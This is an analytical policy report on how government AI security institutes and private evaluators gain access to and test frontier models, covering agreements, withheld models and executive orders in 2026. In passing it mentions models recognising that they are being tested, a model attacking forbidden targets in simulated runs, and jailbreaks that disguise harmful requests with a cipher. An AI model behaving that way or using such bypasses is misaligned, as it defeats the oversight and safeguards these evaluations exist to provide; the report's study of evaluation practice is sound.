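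OpenAI has given outside evaluators very different amounts of access. In 2025 AISI had months with unreleased safeguards and internal documents. In 2026 the independent evaluator Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Apollo judged that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had so little time. A developer could call either arrangement appropriate. The EU's AI Office, which organised the drafting of the Code, belongs to the Network, so the institutes' experience could have influenced the text. But the requirement is so general that it could equally have come from METR, academic researchers or the developers.

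SB 53 resembles the institutes' work in how it divides responsibilities between companies and government. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can then verify their claims. The statute requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but a company could comply by reporting that it had used none. *Trust but Verify* traces the approach to the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, so any influence from the institutes is indirect. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

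A federal law might give an institute a more definite role. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* proposes that Congress draw on the state laws and have the federal government lead testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger US center. This is still a developer's proposal, and the same law would replace differing state rules with a single national regime, which OpenAI wants for its own reasons.

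The Accord shows no visible influence from the institutes. The companies that signed it agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. An independent board committee oversees the findings and the company's response. These terms resemble financial auditing more than AISI's tests. Such an auditor checks whether a company has a control and follows it, whereas an institute tests what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold under attack. The two kinds of assessment overlap only where the control is itself a safeguard on the model.

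Desai mainly objects that the Accord does not define who may act as an assessor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could meet its commitment by hiring a firm that had helped design its controls, and another by giving full access to a firm with no ties to it. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would profit from stricter rules on who may do them. The gap is still real, because customers cannot tell the two assessments apart without knowing the assessor's ties to the company and level of access.

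Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose filling part of this gap by making Inspect the standard tool for public bodies, nonprofits, labs and the whole assurance industry, meaning the firms that check AI systems for a fee. New firms could then enter the market without building their own software, and British firms could recruit people who already know Inspect. AISI would keep a role in shaping the field even if it lost early access to models. The proposal would need lasting government support and a political decision to widen AISI's remit beyond security research.

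Inspect could make assessors' tests easier to compare, but it cannot show whether an assessor is independent or whether a board committee reads the findings. Competition may also discourage firms from sharing a method. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite projections that the global market could reach $276 billion by 2030, and a firm hoping for a share of that has reason to sell its own method instead. DSIT already calls Inspect "an international reference point", but Inspect is the department's own product. No law or contract yet requires anyone to use it.

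### Who started what

A practice can appear in an institute's guidance, a system card and a law without having begun at the institute. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 reported tests by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. On 5 October 2023, four weeks before AISI opened, Anthropic sent the British government a letter titled *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*, which covered nine areas of safety, including red teaming and model evaluations. The government had chosen those areas, so it was already asking companies about such tests when it had only a taskforce to run its own.

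The table separates what came before the institutes from what they seem to have added.

| Practice | Before the institutes | What the institutes added | Their part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Developers and nonprofits did it by 2023 | Public money, security expertise and harder tests | Endorsed and improved it |
| Testing by outsiders before release | A nonprofit tested GPT-4 | Government testers at several developers | Spread it |
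| Attacking safeguards with inside access | Companies had their own red teams | Months of repeated attacks by a government team | Spread it, and perhaps invented this form |
| A common format for running and logging tests | Teams mostly wrote their own software | Inspect | Invented a widely used version |
| Auditing a company's controls | Accounting and security firms did it | Nothing visible | None |

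An institute can improve a method that others also use, as AISI did with cyber ranges, which test a model on a simulated network. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of companies' safety tests, describes a developer's cyber range with five scenarios of light to medium difficulty. AISI's Zero Energy is far harder, and that difficulty is AISI's own contribution.

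After Inspect, the institutes' strongest claim to originality is the repeated testing of safeguards. In an early description of its approach, AISI planned to retest models after release whenever a developer made a significant change, such as adding web search or allowing users to fine-tune the model. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded that long collaborations find more than single evaluations do, and both credited the institutes' teams with finding flaws that the companies had missed. The order of events is consistent with AISI having influenced the companies, but also with the simpler explanation that they borrowed the routine from ordinary software security, where testers attack a product for as long as people use it.

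The developers' choice of testers also doesn't show conclusively whether the institutes set evaluation norms. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists AISI, the US center and METR as outside evaluators, so a company that lost one of them could still say that outsiders had tested its models. The governments' specialists would be harder to replace, particularly in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, where Anthropic values their expertise most.

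Developers have also influenced the institutes. AISI, for example, used Anthropic's tool Petri on Astra. The resulting finding also relied on AISI's scenarios and OpenAI's disclosure, so none of the three organisations can claim the practice as its own.

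## The developers' consent to testing

AISI could test GPT-6 Astra before release only because OpenAI agreed. Developers and institutes usually arrange such access through a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that records what each side intends to do but normally creates no legal duty. A developer that has signed one can still withhold its next model or offer access on worse terms.

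### The American agreements

The US center announced its first agreements on 29 August 2024, one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI. The agreements gave the center access to each company's major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on the models' risks. The center also planned to work with AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

The Trump administration kept these agreements but renegotiated them. On 5 May 2026 the center, then called CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the older partnerships now reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* cites a spokesperson who confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic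 and OpenAI continue under updated memoranda.

Both companies therefore kept consenting after a change of president, a new name for the center and new priorities. This fits the view that the center's authority depends on developers' willingness to have their models tested. But the companies had other reasons to cooperate that spring. Axios pointed out that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering clearance of new models before their release. The three agreements must have taken more than a day to negotiate, but the companies may have known about the plans before the press did.

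By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of advanced models that the companies had not yet released.

### From signature to report

After signing a memorandum, the developer and the institute still have to settle which version of a model the institute gets, what it learns about that version, how long it has to test it, where it works and what it may publish.

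The version evaluators need depends on the purpose of the test. Evaluators measuring what a model can do need a version that doesn't refuse requests, and NIST reports that developers frequently supply the center with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Testing whether the safeguards work requires the finished product with all its safeguards in place. A developer may therefore have to supply several versions. For Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, an ordinary pre-release version, a "helpful-only" version without refusals, and two with safeguards.

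A mistake in the set-up can waste this access. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, a configuration problem kept it from verifying the final safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI had to rely on OpenAI to supply a working version in time, whereas an institute with its own copy could have corrected the settings and rerun the test.

Information about the model matters too. Charnock and colleagues list training data, the planned configuration, the developer's own test results and details of the safeguards. Access to a model's written reasoning can also affect which models evaluators can compare. When Apollo Research studied how often Astra recognised that it was being tested, Apollo compared it with GPT-5.5 instead of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no access to Sol's reasoning.

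Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model and information about it in three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: they also see some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
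| AL3 | White-box: they can inspect all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

Black-box access can include a helpful-only model, switched-off filters and the model's written reasoning. Everything in OpenAI's description of AISI's work on Astra would fit this definition, so even access that sounds generous may not let evaluators examine the model's internals.

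Developers allow anywhere from no time to more than 20 working days for testing. In 2025, AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while AISI spent months on OpenAI's safeguards. A week may be too short. If a model attacks forbidden targets in 1% of runs, evaluators need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If each run takes five hours and the developer allows ten at a time, the test takes 150 hours, or a little over six days. That would leave almost no time to repair a faulty task and start again.

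Evaluators can test a model without receiving its parameters, by sending requests to the developer's computers through a controlled interface. The American agreements also support testing in classified environments, which should help with questions about weapons and cyberattacks that officials cannot put to a model on an ordinary company server. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the center convenes from specialists at several agencies.

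Developers have reasons to limit this access. An evaluator who sees a model's word probabilities can work out some details of its size and design. An evaluator who tests several companies' models might accidentally pass knowledge from one company to another. The developer's staff also have to set up the access and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues think companies can handle most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, activity logs and supervised reading rooms.

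That seems right about leaks but less convincing about time, because two more weeks of testing may delay a launch, and a confidentiality agreement doesn't make up for the lost sales. Outside evaluators also may not be the weakest point in a company's security. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, said the companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

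If a developer could veto an institute's report, the public would see only the results that the developer was willing to release. AISI published its own account of Astra with a higher rate of attacks than the one in OpenAI's card, so OpenAI either could not prevent publication or chose not to. The American position is less clear. The center's public reports cover only a small part of its 40 or more evaluations, and NIST did not mention publication rights or a minimum testing period when it announced the May agreements. Some results may be classified, and the companies may have a say over the release of others.

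### AISI's voluntary arrangements

Developers promised AISI access to their models but were slow to provide it. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not let AISI test new models before release. By the end of that year, AISI had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Some of the newer arrangements are for research. In December 2025 Google DeepMind signed a memorandum with AISI to share access to its models, data and ideas. AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the day the US center announced its own agreement with the company. The British partnership covers high-risk capabilities, tests of safeguards, and research on how society can withstand the effects of AI.

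Research partnerships can give an institute's staff more time with a company's engineers than they would get in the week before a launch. But these partnerships do not necessarily include early access to every new model, and a company could continue a research project with AISI while withholding its strongest model.

### The models withheld in 2026

In June 2026, before AISI missed one of Anthropic's models, the American government imposed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that cut off foreign users. Anthropic then got permission to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to its statement, reproduced in Constellation Research's *Anthropic says Mythos 5 gets approval for small set of select customers*. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

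On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, the industry group it had formed around the first Mythos model. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first major model AISI had missed. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, made the narrower claim that it was the first Anthropic model AISI had missed. Either claim can be true only of the period since regular testing began, because developers were slow to give access to their models in early 2024.

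Anthropic did not explain the decision publicly. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described a fear that Washington alone would review frontier models. The Cabinet Office answered that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

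On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The official explained that the developers are "American companies" and that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models.

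A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Neither company would comment. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), developers could now share models with AISI without getting into trouble with the administration. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that early testing would continue. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) includes results from a pre-release version.

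| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No, according to the Financial Times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes, according to OpenAI and the British government |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not, but Anthropic did not confirm this |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not, but OpenAI did not confirm this |
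| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Yes, according to AISI |

The evidence is weakest for the three models of 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, identified them as the ones the White House wanted to review first, but they were already on sale when Politico published its story. If AISI had not tested them by then, it could no longer do so before release, though it could still use the public versions.

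Some later reports also blur the differences between models. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, wrote that Anthropic had not shared "its Mythos model" with AISI. The model must be Mythos 5.1, since AISI tested the Mythos preview in April and has published findings on Mythos 5.

Astra is harder to explain, because the American official described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model, yet AISI tested Astra before its release on 3 September. American agencies may have finished with Astra early enough for AISI to test it before release, or the policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested. Officials may also have worried more about the Mythos models, which were already under export controls in June. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

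The usual figure for the interruption's length, 17 days, is the time between two newspaper reports. If the interruption began with the release of Mythos 5.1, it lasted about 40 days. If AISI kept its access to OpenAI's models until the middle of September, the interruption was shorter for OpenAI than for Anthropic.

### Two consents

Anthropic's restriction on Mythos 5.1 seems to have applied to foreign bodies in general. When Anthropic announced the model, it said that only American organisations could use it and that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but did not get Mythos 5.1 either. AISI regained access with the next Mythos model, after the White House had changed its position. This sequence makes it unlikely that Anthropic turned against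 British testing and then changed its mind.

Butcher went further and wrote that a White House order had prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. That may be true, but Politico described a request, not an order, and reported it more than three weeks after the model's release. Nobody has said publicly when officials made the request. Anthropic may have anticipated what the government wanted, or officials may have asked privately before 1 September. In either case, Anthropic had reason to cooperate, since the government had cut off the company's foreign customers less than three months earlier.

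AISI therefore gets early access to an American model only if both the developer and the US government consent. The British government can lobby both but controls neither. Lobbying between governments seems to have ended the interruption. The Telegraph credited Narayan's efforts behind the scenes, while Narayan credited a summit with King Charles that had brought ministers and technology executives together. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on foreign technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

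The US center is in a safer position than AISI. It also needs the developers' consent, but the government that could obstruct its testing is its own. Institutes in Japan, Canada and elsewhere are probably as exposed as AISI, because the American official spoke of partners in general.

AISI loses little if an American review takes two days, because it can test the model afterwards, but if the review lasts until the launch, AISI can't test before release, even though nobody has formally refused. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than the US center. On that view, letting the Americans go first gives the team with less capacity the most useful time with the model.

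Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute was harsher, The Next Web reported, arguing that a British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". This was because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, McBride said, and might see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. AISI's test of Mythos 5.2 suggests that access was not already ending, but it does not refute a prediction about the next two years, especially because the White House gave way only after pressure from an ally.

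Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, blamed the reliance on developers volunteering and wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. A British law could remove the need for the developer's consent, at least for models that a company wants to sell in Britain, but it could not remove the need for the US government's consent. If Britain required a developer to submit a model for testing and the US banned its export, the developer would probably obey the US ban and release the model late in Britain, or not at all.

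### What an institute can do without permission

An institute can download an open-weight model without anyone's consent. This also gives it the deepest technical access, because with the parameters it can inspect the model's internals and retrain it. AISI can therefore examine a Chinese open model more thoroughly than an American closed one to which it has only black-box access. But downloading a model doesn't give it the developer's training data or internal test results.

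Released closed models are harder to test. An institute can open an ordinary account, but the safeguards then hide much of what the model can do, and usage limits may prevent enough runs for a reliable result, as Charnock and colleagues warn. By OpenAI's figures, Astra with its normal safeguards completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a working demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. Under Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders, the figure was 92%.

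Some models remain unavailable to ordinary customers after release. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access to Mythos 5.1 as limited to a small set of vetted organisations, so AISI could not buy a subscription on 2 September and begin the test it had missed. As developers restrict more of their strongest models in this way, an institute will need permission to test them after release as well as before.

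AISI can publish tools, write guidance and do research without early access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it should also work on AI verification and on ways to identify agents and trace what they do. They think AISI could be an honest broker in such work because neither AI superpower created it. This work is a sensible way to reduce AISI's dependence on developers, although a tool for testing frontier models will eventually become less useful if AISI cannot try it on them.

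### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers also give early access to organisations with no government connection, and some of that access now goes deeper than a test before release. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that bank supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

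OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. Before publication, OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could matter a great deal, since a report on a dangerous model is less useful two months after the model's release.

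An evaluator therefore does not need to be part of a government to get access, and may get more access if it isn't. Someone who works inside the company might see how it supervises training and uses models internally, which an institute testing a finished model cannot see. METR's publication terms at Anthropic are also clearer than anything in NIST's announcement of the May agreements.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates how secure METR's access is. Examiners have legal powers, and a bank cannot remove them because it dislikes their findings. METR is there by invitation, so Anthropic could end the arrangement or leave METR out of a particular project. Publicly withdrawing the invitation would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but AISI had the same protection when it missed Mythos 5.1.

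Private evaluators may also be less exposed to decisions like the one the White House made in September. METR is American, so a rule favouring American reviewers would not obviously exclude it. Apollo Research belongs to the British industry that grew up around AISI, but it still tested Astra before release and later joined OpenAI's programme. However, OpenAI announced that programme a month after the White House reversed its request, so Apollo's participation does not show what would have happened while the request was in force.

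## The backing of the state

Some developers now give nonprofits such as METR as much access as they give the institutes, or more, although no government backs these nonprofits. If state backing adds to an institute's authority, it must do so through something a nonprofit can't easily get. A government can offer money, computing time, secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, secure buildings and diplomatic help. Companies also know, without any official saying so, that a government can regulate them if they don't cooperate.

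### What a government can offer

The US center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News, which puts AISI's at roughly $80 million (£60 million). AISI has more than 100 technical staff, by DSIT's count, while the Associated Press calls the American division "tiny". Canada founded its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, which is less per year than the US center gets. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them write policy or apply the AI Act rather than test models.

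In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would raise AISI's budget by about half if spread over four years, or triple it if spent in one. The money is part of a package that HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented partly as protection against threats.

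Money buys engineers, tokens and the months it takes to build something like Zero Energy. Developers listen to a tester who finds things they missed, so a bigger budget should help indirectly. But money has not bought access. The US center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and DSIT credits AISI with testing more than 30 models. The two figures count different things, but developers clearly did not give the richer institute eight times as much to test. The richer institute lost access in September 2026. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US center more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer wants a more capable government tester.

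Computing time seems to matter less, and it is hard to find a case in which a developer changed anything because an institute had a supercomputer. AISI can run large open-weight models on public supercomputers, but closed models run on the developer's own machines regardless of what hardware the institute has.

Secret knowledge is harder to replace. A developer can see that its model explains a step in making a nerve agent, but may not know whether real weapons programmes got stuck at that step. Officials who have read the intelligence can tell the company. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI works with the national security community and government experts, and Anthropic has said it values such expertise highly. Even so, most of the repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2025 followed attacks that a skilled outsider could have tried without secret knowledge, such as disguising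 a harmful request with a cipher.

A secure building lets officials ask a model classified questions and reassures developers that a version without safeguards will not leak. But OpenAI also lent such a version to SecureBio, a nonprofit, so only the classified work requires a government building.

Diplomacy has helped AISI more visibly. In June 2026 a government minister told the House of Lords that very few organisations besides AISI had received Mythos and Fable ahead of release. Less than three months later, AISI did not get early access to Mythos 5.1. Lobbying between governments seems to have restored its access. A nonprofit could not have sent a minister to Washington, though an American one might not have needed a government's help to get access.

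The threat of state action is the hardest of these to measure, because a company that gives way in advance leaves no record of why. But the American government did act in 2026. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after the government imposed controls on them. The government also hurt itself, because parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, lost Mythos 5 after the White House set limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), citing a CNBC story, reported that by July the developers also needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners, which they used to choose themselves. The White House called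 participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

A company that has had to switch off its best products has good reason to respond to officials. But this kind of power makes a developer attentive to the White House, and to a testing body only if the White House wants that. No public evidence suggests that either measure led a developer to adopt a testing method. The threat of new legislation is weaker at present. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

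### Executive Order 14409 and the Accord

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, four weeks after the US center announced its latest agreements with developers. He gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they also had to develop a voluntary framework for developers to show covered models to the government early.

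The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not mention the US center. It mentions the center's parent, NIST, only as one of the bodies to consult. The lead agencies are the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks.

| Task | Who leads or decides | NIST's part |
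|---|---|---|
| Design the classified tests and the threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |
| Decide whether a model is "covered" | The director of the NSA | Not on the list of those to consult |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |
| Choose the partners who get early access | Developers together with the government | Not specified |

Lawyers at Ropes & Gray (2026) called it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency in the lead for evaluating commercial AI. The choice is defensible for cybersecurity, since the NSA knows more about cyberattacks than NIST does. But the order would not cover a model that could help with a biological weapon if it was mediocre at hacking.

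The government gets a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The period ends at that handover, which may come before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to banks and hospitals on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government can have it from 1 September. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

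CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the order in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* as largely an expansion of existing industry practice to more federal agencies. If that is right, the order is good evidence that government testing of unreleased models is being adopted more widely. Developers had been showing such models to AISI and the US center since 2024, and an administration hostile to regulation then asked the security agencies to do something similar. The US center, which had built up the practice in America, did not get the leading role.

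The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists several possible gaps in the new process: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also came with no new money. Companies that take part may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results. Institutes often lack this information, so the security agencies may end up knowing more about a model than the specialists at the US center or AISI.

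Another objection is that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and, after consulting other officials, makes the final decision on which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch errors. Liu proposes that existing government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, because they have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. There is good reason to keep the tests secret, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. But cleared outsiders could check the NSA's work without publishing it, so secrecy doesn't require one agency to do both jobs.

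Even the unclassified side of the arrangement has been kept from the public. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had still not released it, CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

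The White House Accord of 29 September is public, but it gives government testers no role. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the six companies that signed it agreed to accept outside audits and to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. Lutnick had given the US center a similar job, but under the Accord the companies do it among themselves. Trump called the Accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

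### Political control of the US center

When Lutnick renamed the US center in June 2025, he gave it a mission that stressed national security and American competitiveness. The British government had renamed its institute, AISI, four months earlier for partly similar reasons. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better reflected AISI's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Both governments moved their institutes towards security, at least in name. AISI went on to publish findings that must have been unwelcome to American developers, while the US center had less and less freedom to do the same.

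In April 2026, the center's new director lost the job within days. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, Lutnick that month invited two White House officials to help manage the center. They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In June, the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

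The halt was not complete, because the center's joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, appeared in July. The assessment put Kimi K3 behind American models. Officials may have objected mainly to public reports on American models, or they may have made an exception for work with an ally. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center's reports had stopped.

On 12 October Reuters reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would work under Kratsios and Cairncross. By early November the center still had no permanent leader. The head of NIST was also its acting director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

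A White House official explained the move by saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. This argument has some merit, because the order of June 2026 gives the main tasks to other agencies, and a small office in a department that is only consulted could easily hear about decisions too late to affect them. Some defenders also think the center could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

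Critics fear that officials will alter or mute the center's findings to please the tech industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope is for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to carry out policy in the public interest. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but this should not reassure people much, because the center now publishes too little for outsiders to check. They would normally notice a change by comparing the center's figures with someone else's, as they could when AISI and OpenAI gave different rates for Astra's simulated attacks.

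Both sides may be right. The center's advice could carry more weight inside the government, while any findings it publishes carry less weight outside it.

### Can a body set norms without publishing?

Findings shared privately can change a product, as OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent showed. When the aim is to fix one company's model, telling the company confidentially may work better than publishing a report, because it doesn't alert attackers.

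An evaluation norm is a shared expectation, so it has to be public. Other developers and independent evaluators cannot use a method they have never seen. If a company quietly stops following it, journalists and lawmakers will not know enough to ask why. A body that advises each developer separately and publishes nothing is closer to a consultant than to a setter of norms.

In a middle case, the six or so companies that matter most would all go through the same secret tests every few months. They would soon learn what the testers look for, and might come to expect it of each other. The executive order allows the agencies to share their assessments with developers where appropriate, and Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, made the related point that a largely confidential process could still influence how companies develop and use AI. The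 group could have real norms of its own, but outsiders could not check whether its members followed them or object that the norms were too weak.

The methods the center has already published also keep some influence. The Network based its guidance for new evaluators on the center's draft AI 800-2, which remains available whatever happens to the center's reports. But AI testing methods go out of date quickly. The draft was written before the incidents of 2026 and contains little on the internet controls that AISI now thinks essential. If the center's staff cannot publish what they have learned since, other bodies will write the next version.

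### The EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Office has legal powers that AISI and the US center lack. Since August 2026 the European Commission, working through the AI Office, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. Under the AI Act it can first demand documents and, if these do not settle the question, require access to the model through an interface or other technical means. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

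An evaluator with this power doesn't need a developer's goodwill to see the next model. It can also insist on information that developers sometimes withhold from AISI, such as a model's written reasoning.

So far, however, the AI Office does not seem to have had more influence than AISI on how anyone tests a model. Anthropic built Petri on AISI's software, and OpenAI tested its monitoring against jailbreaks that AISI had found. It is difficult to name a tool or type of test from the AI Office that a developer now uses. The AI Office helped run the cyber tests in the Network's third joint exercise, but AISI led them.

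This is partly because four months is very short for a new enforcer, and partly because the law governs whether developers evaluate their models more than how they do it. The AI Act and the Code of Practice can oblige a developer to evaluate a model and to involve outsiders, but the Code leaves terms such as "appropriate" access open, and a company could satisfy it with many different tests. AISI has no such power, but it has spent three years working out what a good test looks like. The two kinds of influence could well combine. If the AI Office started to require logs in a common format, or to judge companies' evaluations against the Network's guidance, it would turn methods that came largely from the British and American institutes into binding requirements.

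The AI Office's powers are also limited geographically, because the AI Act covers models that companies place on the EU market. Anthropic initially restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, so the AI Office probably had no legal basis for demanding access to it. European officials depend on American consent for such a model almost as much as British officials do.

### Whether AISI should have a basis in law

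AISI describes itself as the first state-backed organisation of its kind, but legally it is only a directorate of a government department. Ministers renamed it in 2025 without asking Parliament, and they could merge or close it in the same way. This matters now because the government that took office in July 2026 planned to abolish that department, according to Computer Weekly. The new government also gave Narayan a place in the cabinet as AI minister and involved the prime minister's office directly in AI policy.

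For now the change of government seems to have helped AISI. The new ministers increased its funding within a few months and got its access to American models restored. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) went directly from AISI's two directors to the prime minister on 29 November, and his office published it the next day. Few directorates have such direct access to the prime minister, but a later prime minister could lose interest.

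People who want a statutory AISI may want different things. A law could make AISI permanent and protect its independence. It could give AISI a right to test models, which is roughly what the government's clause of October 2026 would do by letting officials inspect AI companies and test their systems. Or it could let AISI block a release, which would turn it from an adviser into a regulator. A bill could do all three, but the arguments for each are different.

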